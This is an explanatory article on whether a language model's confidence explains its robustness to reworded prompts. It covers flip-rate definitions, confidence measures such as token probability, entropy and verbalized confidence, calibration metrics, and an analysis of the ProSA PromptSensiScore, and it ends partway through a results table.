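# Does a language model's confidence explain its robustness to reworded prompts?

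## What the claim says and the terms it uses

A large language model takes in a text, called the prompt, and computes what text should follow. People ask for the same thing in different words, and sometimes the wording changes the answer. Researchers call this prompt sensitivity. *ProSA* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) linked it to the model's confidence, finding that rewording the prompt changed little on questions where the model gave its answers a high probability. The paper also drew a stronger conclusion, that prompt sensitivity is essentially a reflection of the model's confidence.

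*Inverse-Free Wilson Loops for Transformers* (2025) includes the test question "Which is larger?" with the options A) 2¹⁰⁰, B) 10³⁰, C) they are equal, and D) not enough information. The answer is A, because 2¹⁰⁰ is roughly 1.27 × 10³⁰. One of the paper's rewordings is "Compare 2¹⁰⁰ and 10³⁰. Which is bigger?", which leaves the arithmetic unchanged. Suppose Model 1 answers A to both versions, while Model 2 answers A to the original and B to the rewording. Whether Model 2 answers correctly then depends on how the user words the question.

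### From prompt to answer

*Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (Liu and Chu, 2026) describes the computation in a transformer, the design behind the models it studies. The model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It looks up a list of numbers for each token, adds information about the token's position, and passes the lists through a stack of layers. In every layer, a position can draw on the positions to its left but not on those to its right. By the end, the list at the last position, called its hidden state, can hold information from the whole prompt. An output layer converts that hidden state into one raw score, called a logit, for each token in the model's vocabulary. A reworded prompt has different tokens, so it produces a different hidden state and different logits, even when the final answer stays the same.

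A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities. If $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$, its probability is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The resulting probabilities are all positive and add up to 1, and the token with the highest logit always gets the highest probability. The probabilities depend only on the gaps between logits, so adding 3 to every logit doesn't change them. Two measures of confidence are the logit margin, which is the gap between the logits of the top two answers, and the entropy of the probabilities, which is how spread out they are.

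To choose an answer from the model's probabilities, greedy decoding always takes the token with the highest probability. Sampling instead draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, so the same prompt can produce different answers on different runs. Zhuo and colleagues used greedy decoding. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) also made decoding deterministic in *Same Question, Different Answers*, so that they could attribute a change of answer to the model's handling of the wording rather than to chance. When an answer is longer than one token, the model adds the chosen token to the text and repeats the whole computation. A multiple-choice letter takes only one round, which makes it convenient for studying confidence.

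Here are invented numbers for the two imaginary models. The logit is always 0.5 for C and 0 for D, and the probabilities are calculated over only the four letters.

| | Wording | Logit of A | Logit of B | Probability of A | Probability of B | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | "Which is larger?" | 5.0 | 2.0 | 94% | 5% | A |
| Model 1 | "Compare…" | 4.2 | 2.6 | 81% | 16% | A |
| Model 2 | "Which is larger?" | 3.1 | 2.7 | 56% | 37% | A |
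| Model 2 | "Compare…" | 2.3 | 3.3 | 25% | 68% | B |

The rewording lowers the logit of A by 0.8 and raises the logit of B by 0.6 in both models, but only Model 2 changes its answer. Whether rewordings affect real models this uniformly is an empirical question.

### Items, variants and flips

An item is one question or task, whatever its wording (Zhuo and colleagues say "instance"). A prompt variant is one of several wordings of the same item, all meant to have the same correct answer. A flip is a change in the model's answer between two variants of the same item. Model 2 flips on the item above, and Model 1 does not. Prompt robustness is how consistently a model gives the same answer across an item's variants, and prompt sensitivity is the opposite.

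The flip rate sounds as if it should be equally simple, but researchers compute it in several ways. Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *PSF-Med*, a benchmark of questions about chest X-rays, define it per question. With $M(q)$ for the model's answer to the original question and $P(q)$ for the set of its paraphrases,

$$\text{Flip}(M,q) = 1 \text{ if } M(p) \neq M(q) \text{ for at least one } p \in P(q), \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise,}$$

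and the flip rate is the average over all questions. Under this rule an item with one changed answer among five paraphrases counts as a full flip. Counted per paraphrase, as in the benchmark's main results table, the same item contributes one change in five. The per-question figure also tends to climb as researchers add paraphrases, since each one is another chance to catch the model out. *Stability-Aware Prompt Optimization for Clinical Data Abstraction* (2026) keeps both a yes-or-no indicator and a continuous rate for each item. One could also drop the privileged "original" and count the share of all pairs of wordings that disagree. Sadanandan and Behzadan tried this on 500 questions and found that it correlated with their own rate at 0.94 and ranked the models in the same order, so for comparing models this particular choice seems not to matter much.

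A bigger difference is whether a study counts changes in the answer or changes in its correctness. *Evaluating LLM Robustness Under Domain-Specific Prompt Perturbations in Public Health Applications* (2026) counts every changed label, including a switch from one wrong answer to another. Under the same kind of perturbation, Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4.1-Nano both flipped on about 19.5% of samples, but Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy fell by 6 points and GPT-4.1-Nano's by 8. GPT-4.1-Nano lost more correct answers, while Qwen2.5-7B more often switched from one wrong answer to another. *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* (2026), a benchmark of small changes to French inputs, reports flips from correct to incorrect. Faghih and colleagues use "flip rate" even more narrowly, to mean how often a question that the model got right in its original wording comes out wrong by majority vote across the paraphrases. Two papers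 can therefore report quite different flip rates for the same behaviour.

Accuracy alone is a poor substitute for any of these measures, because gains and losses on individual questions can cancel out. Faghih and colleagues found this with the small model Qwen 3 1.7B on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The model had exactly the same accuracy on the original questions as it had by majority vote over their paraphrases, but the grade on the original wording differed from the majority grade for 23% of the questions.

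### What counts as a rewording

"Prompt variation" covers several different things. One is paraphrase, which rewords the question itself. For example, Sadanandan and Behzadan pair "Is there a pneumothorax?" with "Does this X-ray show a collapsed lung?", which mean the same thing to a clinician.

A template change alters the text around the question but not the question itself. Zhuo and colleagues wrote 12 templates for each dataset. One is just the question, the options and the word "Answer:". Another opens by describing the model as an exceptionally resourceful assistant, and others end by asking for a reply of A, B, C or D. Liu and Chu fitted a regression that predicts a token's logit from the template and the question. In nine of their eleven models, the template accounted for more of the variation than the question did. All eleven models are small, with at most about 4 billion parameters.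 A large effect on logits also doesn't necessarily change many answers, because a template that raises the logits of all the options equally leaves the answer the same.

Typos and formatting changes, such as swapped letters, extra spaces and stray capitals, form another group. Liu and Chu measured how far these edits and paraphrases move the model's hidden state. In most cases typos moved it furthest, followed by spacing and capitalisation, then paraphrases. They attribute this to typos breaking familiar words into unfamiliar tokens. Their paraphrases replaced only one to three words, so the ordering may not hold for a question that someone rewrites from scratch.

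Some rewrites change a prompt's meaning, in which case a different answer is not a fault. Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Predictive Entropy as a Joint Screen for Error and Paraphrase Instability*, point out that "Is X present?" and "Can you rule out X?" should get opposite answers. Researchers try to exclude such cases. Faghih and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini write their paraphrases, discarded any that shared 80% or more of their words with the original, and ran two automatic checks that the meaning was preserved. Human annotators then reviewed about 1,250 pairs and agreed that the two questions had the same meaning in 92% to 98% of cases.

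The boundary between rewording a question and changing its meaning is still blurry. In *PSF-Med*, swapping in a synonym produced flip rates of 6% to 8%, restructuring the sentence produced 10% to 15%, and changing "Is there X?" to something like "Is there any sign of X?" produced 25% to 35%. Sadanandan and Behzadan count the pairs in this last group as equivalent, and their filter accepted them. But a careful radiologist might well say yes to "any sign" of a condition and no to its presence, so some of those flips may be reasonable responses to a slightly different question.

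The claim about confidence covers both paraphrases and template changes. Zhuo and colleagues' confidence experiment used only templates, so extending its findings to paraphrases requires separate evidence.

### Correlation, prediction, explanation

"Confidence is linked to robustness" can mean three things, each needing different evidence. The weakest version is a correlation, in which the model's answers tend to change less often under rewording on items where it is more confident. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (2026) cites the finding in this form. A researcher can check it with only a confidence figure and a sensitivity figure for each item in a set.

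Prediction is harder, because confidence measured on wordings already tried, ideally just one, has to identify the items that will flip under untried wordings. A real difference in average confidence between stable and flipping items can be too weak for this. Suppose stable items average 80% confidence and flipping items average 75%, with both groups widely scattered. With enough items, the difference would be statistically unmistakable, but using confidence to guess whether any single item will flip would still be little better than tossing a coin.

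If confidence explains robustness, then an answer survived rewording because the model was confident, and lower confidence, with everything else equal, would have made the answer more likely to change. This is a causal claim, so showing that confidence predicts robustness is not enough to establish it. If a fact appears thousands of times in the training text, in many phrasings, the model might both give the right answer a high probability and recognise the question however it is worded. Confidence would then predict robustness very well without causing it. Zhuo and colleagues move from the correlation to the explanation within a single paper, calling prompt sensitivity "essentially a reflection of the model's confidence level".

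The claim can also be about items or about models. Within one model, the claim is that the model answers more consistently on the questions it is more confident about. Across models, the claim is that models with higher average confidence are more stable on average. Evidence for the first claim is not evidence for the second, because a model can become more confident without becoming more stable. If we double all of Model 2's logits in the table, its probability for A under the original wording rises from 56% to 69%, but the ranking of the options stays the same under every wording, so the model flips exactly as often as before. Zhuo and colleagues themselves warn that comparing confidence across models is not meaningful, because models differ in size and vocabulary size.

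Sadrieh (2026), in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, examined four models from two families and found that a single template is rarely the best or the worst for every example. The interaction between the phrasing and the particular example accounted for 54% of the variability per example on average, and for more than 70% on some tasks. Sticking to one good template therefore offers limited protection, because wording that works for one question may fail on the next.

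### Why a reliable signal would be useful

Newer models are still sensitive to rewording. Faghih and colleagues tested 13 models on factual and mathematical questions, and up to 47% of the questions received conflicting grades across wordings, depending on the model and dataset. For GPT-4.1, the figure was 30% on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, and 15% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Letting the Qwen 3 models reason at length before answering made them more consistent, but considerable instability remained. The newest models in that test date from 2025, so it doesn't show how sensitive current flagship models are. *PSF-Med* includes two somewhat later models, GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, whose answers to chest X-ray questions flipped at rates of 19.3% and 22.8% under rewording. Those were the 500 hardest questions, selected because many models had flipped on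 them, so the rates overstate what an ordinary user would see. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026), a survey, concludes that later models depend less on carefully chosen examples in the prompt but may still react to phrasing, the requested output format or the available tools.

The direct way to test whether an answer is fragile is to reword the question and compare the answers. This requires running the model more than once per question, and somebody has to write the variants and check that they mean the same thing. None of this would be necessary if the probability of a single answer showed whether it was fragile. One of the chest X-ray models that Sadanandan and Behzadan studied is 91% accurate but gives contradictory answers on 13% of items when someone rephrases the question. A doctor who asks only once can't tell which items those are unless the model's probabilities indicate which ones.

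*Stability-Aware Prompt Optimization for Clinical Data Abstraction* examines whether the examples whose answers flip when the prompt is reworded are also the ones on which the model is uncertain. It notes that if they are not, developers have to work on well-calibrated confidence and stable answers separately. Checking confidence instead of rewording the question also requires access to the model's probabilities. Some commercial models return only the answer, so their users would still have to reword the question.

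## How a model's confidence is measured

Researchers measure a model's confidence by reading it from the probabilities the model computes, asking the model to state it, or running the model repeatedly and counting how often it gives the same answer. *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026) defines confidence as the probability that the answer is correct. This is usually what a user wants to know, but none of these methods measures it directly.

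### Probabilities of a single token

Suppose a question has three possible answers, A, B and C, with logits 2, 1 and 0. Since $e^2+e^1+e^0 \approx 7.389+2.718+1 = 11.107$, softmax gives them probabilities of about 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090.

Token confidence is the probability of the highest-ranked answer:

$$c = \max_i p_i$$

Here it is 0.665. The logit margin also equals the logarithm of the ratio of the top two probabilities:

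$$m = z_{(1)} - z_{(2)} = \ln\frac{p_{(1)}}{p_{(2)}}$$

The margin here is 1, so A is $e$ (about 2.7) times as probable as B. The second form is convenient because many services return log probabilities instead of logits. *TASR* (Kieback, Amadasun and colleagues, 2026) computes the margin this way to decide when a question-answering system can stop looking up documents.

Predictive entropy uses all the probabilities:

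$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

The three terms are 0.271, 0.344 and 0.217, so the entropy is about 0.83 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). With three options, entropy ranges from 0, when one answer has all the probability, to $\ln 3 \approx 1.10$, when all three are equally likely.

With only two options, all three measures rank items by confidence in the same order. The top answer's probability is $p = 1/(1+e^{-m})$, which rises with the margin $m$, and the entropy, $-p\ln p-(1-p)\ln(1-p)$, falls as $p$ goes from 0.5 to 1. With three options, the measures can give three different orders, as these invented items show.

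| Item | Probabilities | Token confidence | Logit margin | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50, 0.45, 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.11 | 0.86 |
| 2 | 0.52, 0.24, 0.24 | 0.52 | 0.77 | 1.03 |
| 3 | 0.45, 0.275, 0.275 | 0.45 | 0.49 | 1.07 |

Token confidence ranks the three items 2, 1, 3 from most to least confident, the margin ranks them 2, 3, 1, and entropy ranks them 1, 2, 3. Item 1 has the lowest entropy because the model gives one answer almost no probability, but it has the smallest margin because the other two answers are almost tied.

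Researchers also have to decide which tokens to include when they calculate confidence. A model asked for a letter may give some of its probability to words such as "The", which might start a sentence. If A gets 0.30, B and C get 0.10 each, and other words get the remaining 0.50, the raw confidence in A is 0.30. Dividing by the total for the three letters gives 0.60. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, a May 2026 audit of small models, Karmakar and Chatterjee note that researchers report results from both versions under the same name.

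### Longer answers

For an answer of $T$ tokens, one option is to average the probability of each token, given the prompt $x$ and the tokens before it:

$$\bar p = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Averaging the token probabilities can hide a very uncertain token. If four tokens have probabilities 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, their average is still 0.70. Multiplying the probabilities gives 0.07, the chance of sampling that exact answer, but this product tends to shrink as answers get longer. Kieback and colleagues avoid both problems by using only the margin at the answer's first token, where the model selects its answer. In a pilot with 50 questions, however, a low percentile of the margins across all the answer's tokens correlated better with correctness (0.60) than the first token's margin did (0.38).

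The probability of a text also depends on how the model happens to phrase the answer. Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, give the example of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model asked which lens is thicker at the edges than in the middle. A score based on token probabilities was 0.59 for "Concave lens" and 0.82 for "Concave", which is the same answer. Semantic entropy deals with this by grouping sampled answers that mean the same thing and calculating entropy over the groups:

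$$H_{\text{sem}} = -\sum_{g} P(g \mid x)\ln P(g \mid x)$$

Here $P(g \mid x)$ is the total probability of the answers in group $g$. The calculation needs several samples and a way to judge whether two answers mean the same thing.

### Stated confidence and repeated answers

Verbalized confidence is the number a model writes when someone asks how sure it is. A score $s$ on a scale from 0 to $s_{\max}$ becomes

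$$c_{\text{verbal}} = \frac{s}{s_{\max}}$$

so 8 out of 10 is 0.8. Karmakar and Chatterjee let the model answer and then asked for a decimal between 0 and 1. Asking works with models that hide their probabilities, but the model produces this number in the same way as any other text. A related method asks the model whether its own answer is true and takes the probability of the token "True". It involves a question about confidence, as verbalized confidence does, but still requires access to the probabilities.

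Another approach is to sample $n$ answers to the same prompt and count how many match the most common one, $\hat y$:

$$c_{\text{sample}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}[y_i=\hat y]$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. For the question with logits 2, 1 and 0, about 67 of a hundred samples would be A, so the measure estimates the same quantity as token confidence. Under greedy decoding, every run gives the same answer, so the measure is always 1.

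Agreement among paraphrases has almost the same formula. The difference is that each answer comes from a different prompt variant $x_j$, and $f(x_j)$ is the model's answer to it:

$$c_{\text{para}} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\mathbf{1}[f(x_j)=\hat y]$$

Repeated samples from one prompt show how much the model's answers vary for that wording. Using paraphrases also captures whether rewording changes the answer, which is what confidence is supposed to predict.

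### Calibration and correctness

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Of the answers it gives with 90% confidence, about 90% should be correct. Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts answers into bins by confidence and averages the gap between accuracy and confidence:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\bigr|$$

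$n_b$ is the number of answers in bin $b$, and $N$ is the total. If a model is 90% confident in each of 100 answers and 70 are right, the gap is 0.20. The Brier score is the average of $(c-1)^2$ for correct answers and $c^2$ for incorrect ones, where $c$ is the model's confidence, so lower is better. Karmakar and Chatterjee found that switching between raw and normalised token confidence changed ECE by 0.149 on average across 125 combinations of model, dataset and prompt. In the most extreme case, ECE for the same model and answers fell from 0.891 to 0.066.

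AUROC measures how well confidence separates two groups. For correctness, it is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect separation. For flips, the groups are items whose answers change when the prompt is reworded and items whose answers stay the same. A high AUROC for correctness doesn't guarantee a high AUROC for flips, or the reverse.

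A confidence score can be well calibrated and still be useless. Xia and colleagues simulated 100,000 questions of varying difficulty, with ten answers each. A score of 0.5 for every answer had an ECE of zero, because half the answers were right, but its AUROC was 0.50. A score that depended only on the question's difficulty gave the same number to right and wrong answers to the same question, yet it did well on both measures, with an ECE of 0.01 and an AUROC of 0.83.

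Conversely, a model's confidence can still predict its robustness when it is poorly calibrated. If a model is 95% confident on every item where its answer stays the same across wordings, and 85% confident on every item where its answer changes, confidence separates the two groups perfectly, even if only half the model's answers are correct. A model can also give the same wrong answer to every wording.

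Kieback and colleagues found a large mismatch between confidence and accuracy in Gemma-4-31B. On questions from three general collections, its average logit margin was 9.5, against 4.7 for a Qwen model and 3.7 for Devstral. Yet with one retrieved passage it had the lowest F1 score, which measures word overlap with the correct answer, at 36 against 49 for Qwen and 53 for Devstral. To make the margins comparable, Kieback and colleagues used isotonic regression, which uses questions with known answers to fit a curve from margin to the fraction correct that never falls. After this step, Gemma had the lowest average confidence, 0.42, against 0.52 and 0.49 for the other two. This supports Zhuo and colleagues' warning against comparing raw confidence across models. Within one model, a curve that never falls can create ties but can't reverse the order of two items, so this kind of recalibration does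 little to change which items look fragile.

Kumaran and colleagues asked whether the logit difference reflects the evidence for an answer or just a preference for one answer over another. They showed models images whose difficulty they controlled, such as two patches with different contrast, and varied irrelevant details while keeping the difficulty fixed. Among images of equal difficulty, Qwen 2.5 7B was more often right when the difference between its two logits was larger. As the evidence got stronger, the difference grew on correct answers and shrank on errors, as expected if it tracks noisy evidence. The same pattern held across three perceptual tasks and a memory task, in four models. On complex visual reasoning, the logit difference still predicted correctness, but the full pattern disappeared. Qwen also showed a preference in a task about which of two circles was larger, picking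 "below" only about 12.5% of the time when the evidence was evenly balanced. Logits seem to be a reasonable measure of evidence in simple choices, although a large difference can partly reflect a preference for a particular answer word.

### Stated confidence and token probabilities

In Kieback and colleagues' system, the model rated its confidence from 1 to 5 after each answer, and 96.5% of the ratings were 5. The entropy of the ratings was 0.182 nats, out of a possible 1.609. Asking for the rating before the answer reduced the share of 5s to 62.7% but also lowered F1 by 5 to 7 points. The logit margin varied much more, averaging 6.71 on correct answers and 3.96 on incorrect ones, whereas the average ratings differed by only 0.07. Kieback and colleagues describe this as about 40 times better separation, which exaggerates the advantage because margins run from 0 to about 15 and ratings only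 from 1 to 5. Brier scores give a fairer comparison. After calibration, the margin scored 0.199 and the rating 0.235, against 0.246 for an uninformative guess, so the margin improved on the guess by about four times as much as the rating did.

Karmakar and Chatterjee compared the measures on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult questions with ten options each. Their five main models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, answered only 16% to 29% of the questions correctly. The models' average verbalized confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points above their accuracy, and 25 to 60 points above their token confidence on the same questions. Asking for a percentage instead of a decimal didn't remove the gap. But on four easier benchmarks, verbalized confidence was usually calibrated about as well as token confidence or better, so the gap on MMLU-Pro isn't a fixed property of these models.

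Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) make the most direct comparison in *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, which tests 30 models on eight classification tasks and two free-form tasks. For classification, they compared a stated score from 0 to 10 with the probability of the chosen option. The average correlation across individual questions was only 0.135, but it rose to 0.48 when they averaged both measures over each combination of task, model and prompt. A model can therefore state higher confidence in settings where its probabilities are higher, even if its stated score reveals little about a particular question. Predicting whether rewording will flip an answer requires a measure that works on individual questions.

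Part of the explanation is that the scores barely vary. If a model states 9 or 10 almost every time, its scores can't reflect differences in its probabilities. This was common in instruction-tuned models, which are further trained to follow requests. Their stated confidence was also worse calibrated than that of base models, which lack this training, with an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.287 against 0.191. Zhang and colleagues then added criticism, approval or irrelevant text to the prompt. All three raised the stated confidence and weakened its correlation with the probabilities. Stated scores can still be useful. In a small test with GPT-4.1-nano, weighting 16 sampled answers by their stated confidence raised accuracy to 78%, from 73% with a simple majority vote.

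Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, looked for the source of inflated stated confidence inside two models with 3 billion parameters. Each model answered a factual question and then rated its confidence from 0 to 99. When the answer was wrong, they compared this run with one where they had substituted the correct answer, and traced which parts of the network raised the rating. Disabling 3,000 connections, under 0.6% of the total, removed 74% to 79% of the model's preference for high numbers over low ones. Adjusting ten components while the model gave its rating reduced Qwen2.5-3B's expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.492 to 0.111 on one dataset. This didn't change the answer, which was already in the prompt. Zhao and colleagues stress that they measured the model's tendency to state high confidence, which can differ from its underlying uncertainty.

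Evidence that token probabilities predict robustness therefore doesn't show that stated confidence does.

### Confidence changes with the wording

Rewording a prompt may also change a model's measured confidence, even if the answer stays the same. Xia and colleagues tested this for ten methods of measuring confidence and 11 models, using 1,000 questions from each of four factual datasets. They kept each question fixed and wrote ten versions of the instruction around it, such as "answer the question" and "provide an answer to the question". They used greedy decoding, which involves no random sampling.

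They scored each method on three properties, and all three concern the confidence score, whereas prompt robustness concerns the answer. Robustness is how little the score changes across instructions that lead to the same answer. For each question $i$, they took the standard deviation of the scores $c_{ij}$ across those instructions, averaged it over the $N$ questions, and subtracted the result from 1:

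$$\text{Robustness} = 1-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\text{Std}_j(c_{ij})$$

The other two properties, stability and sensitivity, were measured on ten answers sampled from the same prompt. Stability is how little the confidence score changes between answers with the same meaning. Sensitivity is how much more it changes between answers with different meanings. A good method does well on all three properties.

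| Source of the confidence score | Robustness | Stability | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities of the answer | 0.94–0.95 | 0.92–0.94 | 0.16–0.20 |
| Probability of "True" when asked about the answer | 0.93–0.95 | 0.94–0.97 | 0.18–0.28 |
| Verbalized confidence | 0.98–0.99 | 0.98–1.00 | 0.03–0.08 |
| Classifier reading the hidden state after the answer | 0.86–0.92 | 0.89–0.95 | 0.10–0.23 |
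| Classifier reading the hidden state before the answer | 0.96–0.98 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

Each range covers the four datasets, with scores averaged over models. Most methods were robust and stable but not very sensitive. Verbalized confidence did well on robustness and stability largely because the stated number hardly ever changes. Its robustness fell from 0.986 to 0.913 when Xia and colleagues reworded the request for confidence instead of the instruction to answer. One classifier computes its score from the hidden state before the model answers, so it can't distinguish between answers.

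For token probabilities, a robustness of 0.95 means that the score typically varied by about five percentage points across instructions, which would be enough to obscure a five-point difference between stable and flipping items. Scores on individual questions could vary far more. When asked which element has the symbol Ti, Mistral-123B gave the same answer under all ten instructions, but its score from token probabilities ranged from 0.79 to 1.00, and the probability of "True" from 0.01 to 0.84. Its stated confidence was 1 under five of the instructions and 0 under the other five.

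These robustness scores also leave out the cases of most interest here, because Xia and colleagues dropped any instruction that led to a different answer from the default one. They kept 88% of the instructions on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, but only 64% on PopQA, which includes questions about more obscure people and things. The results therefore show only how confidence varies when the answer stays the same.

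Rewording a prompt can make a model's confidence score impossible to read. With one of Karmakar and Chatterjee's five prompts, Mistral-7B gave a usable number for only 0.2% of film-review sentences. With three others, between 29% and 100% of its responses were usable, depending on the dataset. Researchers usually discard unreadable responses, so the items that remain may not be typical.

### When confidence already includes other wordings

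A study that defines confidence as agreement across paraphrases can't test whether confidence predicts that agreement. Suppose a model answers A, A, A, A and B to five wordings of a question. Its agreement is 0.8, and the share of answers that differ from the majority is 0.2. These two values always add up to 1, so across many questions they have a perfect negative correlation for any model. Xia and colleagues left agreement-based methods out of their comparison for a related reason. Their own scores already compare several responses.

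Researchers can avoid the circularity by measuring agreement on some wordings and predicting flips on others. This is a fair test of prediction, but it shows only that items which flipped before tend to flip again, not why. It also requires the rewording that a confidence score was meant to make unnecessary. Agreement among repeated samples of one wording isn't circular, because it includes no information about the other wordings.

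Sampling over paraphrases is still useful for judging whether an answer is correct. Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping from Meaning*, argue that the answer should depend on what a question means, so a model's uncertainty about it should cover its different wordings. One of their examples pairs "Who was the British Prime Minister after Arthur Balfour?" with "Who succeeded Arthur Balfour as Prime Minister of Britain?". They split the total variation in a model's answers into two parts:

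$$\text{Var}(Y)=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\theta[\text{Var}(Y\mid\theta)]}_{\text{within wordings}}+\underbrace{\text{Var}_\theta(\mathbb{E}[Y\mid\theta])}_{\text{between wordings}}$$

Here $Y$ is the answer, turned into a list of numbers so that similar answers are close together, and $\theta$ is the wording. One model might answer A half the time and B half the time under every wording, while another always answers A to half the wordings and always answers B to the rest. Their answers look identical when pooled across wordings, but all the variation is within wordings for the first model and between wordings for the second. Someone who tried a single wording would find the first model 50% confident and the second 100% confident, even though only the second is sensitive to wording.

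To test the idea, Cox and colleagues compared ways of allocating a fixed number of samples per question, using 1,000 questions from each of two datasets. They report the results as improved calibration, but their measure is AUROC for correctness. With GPT-3.5 and six samples per question on TriviaQA, one sample from each of six paraphrases gave an AUROC of 0.849, compared with 0.790 for six samples from one wording. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, the figures were 0.696 and 0.668. When ordinary entropy was the uncertainty measure, paraphrasing improved AUROC on TriviaQA but not on Natural Questions, so the gain depends partly on the measure used.

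The benefit also depended on the model. On TriviaQA, spreading 12 samples over six paraphrases raised the AUROC of Llama 2 Chat from 0.792 to 0.836, but raised that of the base model, which has not been trained as a chat assistant, only from 0.875 to 0.881. When the samples were divided between two wordings, differences between wordings accounted for 38% of the chat model's variation and 34% of the base model's, compared with about 17% for a model unaffected by wording. A single wording apparently captured less of the chat model's uncertainty than of the base model's, but this comparison covers only one pair of 7-billion-parameter models from 2023.

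## The 2024 study that proposed confidence as the explanation

Zhuo and colleagues released ProSA as a preprint in October 2024 and published it that November in the Findings of EMNLP, a conference on language processing. Most of the paper covers how to measure prompt sensitivity and how it differs between models and tasks. The claim about confidence is based on one short experiment near the end.

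Zhuo and colleagues compared the model's results question by question. Earlier studies usually ran a whole dataset under several prompt templates and compared the overall scores, which can hide gains and losses on individual questions.

### PromptSensiScore

Their measure is PromptSensiScore, or PSS. The researcher gives the model all $n$ variants of an item, scores each answer, and averages the difference in score over every pair of variants:

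$$S=\frac{\sum_{i<j}|Y(p_i)-Y(p_j)|}{n(n-1)/2}$$

Here $Y(p_i)$ is the score of the answer to variant $p_i$, and $n(n-1)/2$ is the number of pairs. If the question has a known answer, the score is 1 for right and 0 for wrong. On open-ended tasks, another model rates the answer's quality from 0 to 1. The PSS of a dataset is the average of $S$ over its items, but Zhuo and colleagues also call the $S$ of a single item its PSS. They generally treat a PSS below 0.1 as high robustness.

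With right-or-wrong scoring, an item's PSS is the chance that two of its variants, picked at random, differ in correctness. The paper's examples have 12 variants each, which make 66 pairs. If the model is right on all 12, no pair differs and the PSS is 0. If it is wrong on one, that variant differs from the other 11, so the PSS is 11/66, or about 0.17. If it is wrong on three, each of the three differs from the nine correct ones, so the PSS is 27/66, or about 0.41.

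The same counting works for any item. If the model is right on $k$ variants out of $n$, then $k(n-k)$ pairs differ. Dividing by the number of pairs and writing $a=k/n$ for the share answered correctly gives

$$\text{PSS}=2a(1-a)\,\frac{n}{n-1}$$

An item's PSS therefore depends only on how many variants the model got right. With 12 variants, it can take just seven values:

| Variants in the minority (right or wrong) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
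|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSS | 0 | 0.17 | 0.30 | 0.41 | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.55 |

Liu and Chu describe PSS as ranging from 0 to 1, but with right-or-wrong scoring it can reach 1 only if there are two variants. An item that the model gets right on half the variants has a PSS of 1 with two variants, 0.67 with four and 0.55 with 12, so scores from studies with different numbers of variants are not on the same scale.

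The formula also ties PSS to accuracy. Averaging it over a dataset gives

$$\text{PSS}=\frac{2n}{n-1}\Bigl[\bar a(1-\bar a)-\text{Var}(a)\Bigr]$$

where $\bar a$ is the model's average accuracy and $\text{Var}(a)$ is how much $a$ varies between items. The variance can't be negative, so accuracy puts a ceiling on PSS. With 12 variants, a model that is 80% accurate can't have a PSS above 0.35, and one that is 95% accurate can't go above about 0.10. The second model almost meets the threshold for high robustness whatever its errors look like. Zhuo and colleagues found a roughly linear relationship between accuracy and PSS on their three easier datasets, and at least part of it is arithmetic. Accuracy doesn't fix the PSS of a dataset completely, though. A model that is 50% accurate has a PSS of 0 if it always gets the same half of the items right.

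An item that the model always gets wrong also has a PSS of 0, meaning perfect robustness, even if the wrong answer keeps changing. Suppose the correct answer is A, and the model answers B to four variants, C to four and D to four. Two variants picked at random get different answers about 73% of the time, but the PSS is still 0. PSS only measures whether correctness is stable, so it misses changes from one wrong answer to another, which are also failures of prompt robustness.

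### The wider study

Zhuo and colleagues tested eight open models on four datasets, with 12 prompt templates per dataset. The datasets were CommonsenseQA (everyday-knowledge questions with five options), ARC-Challenge (elementary science questions with four options), MATH (high school competition problems), and HumanEval (programming problems). Llama3-70B-Instruct was the most robust model on average.

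Otherwise, size did not predict robustness well. InternLM2-7B-Chat and Llama3-8B-Instruct were the next most robust, ahead of several larger models, and the Qwen1.5 models with 7, 14 and 72 billion parameters were about equally sensitive. Zhuo and colleagues still report in the abstract that larger models are more robust. *Stability-Aware Prompt Optimization for Clinical Data Abstraction* summarises the same results as showing that larger models are not uniformly more robust, which fits the results better. Sensitivity also depended on the task. Qwen1.5-14B-Chat was robust on CommonsenseQA but the most sensitive of all eight models on MATH.

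In a separate part of the study, Zhuo and colleagues took 805 prompts from LC AlpacaEval 2.0 and 500 from the harder Arena Hard Auto, two collections of open-ended requests. They had two versions of GPT-4 reword each prompt, then checked and corrected the results by hand. In a sample of 100 pairs per collection, annotators judged that 88% to 92% of the rewordings kept the meaning.

A GPT-4 model scored the responses of five models. Zhuo and colleagues' yardstick was the average difference in quality between the responses of Llama3-8B-Instruct and Llama3-70B-Instruct.

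| | LC AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena Hard Auto |
|---|---|---|
| PSS of the five models | 0.013–0.036 | 0.249–0.266 |
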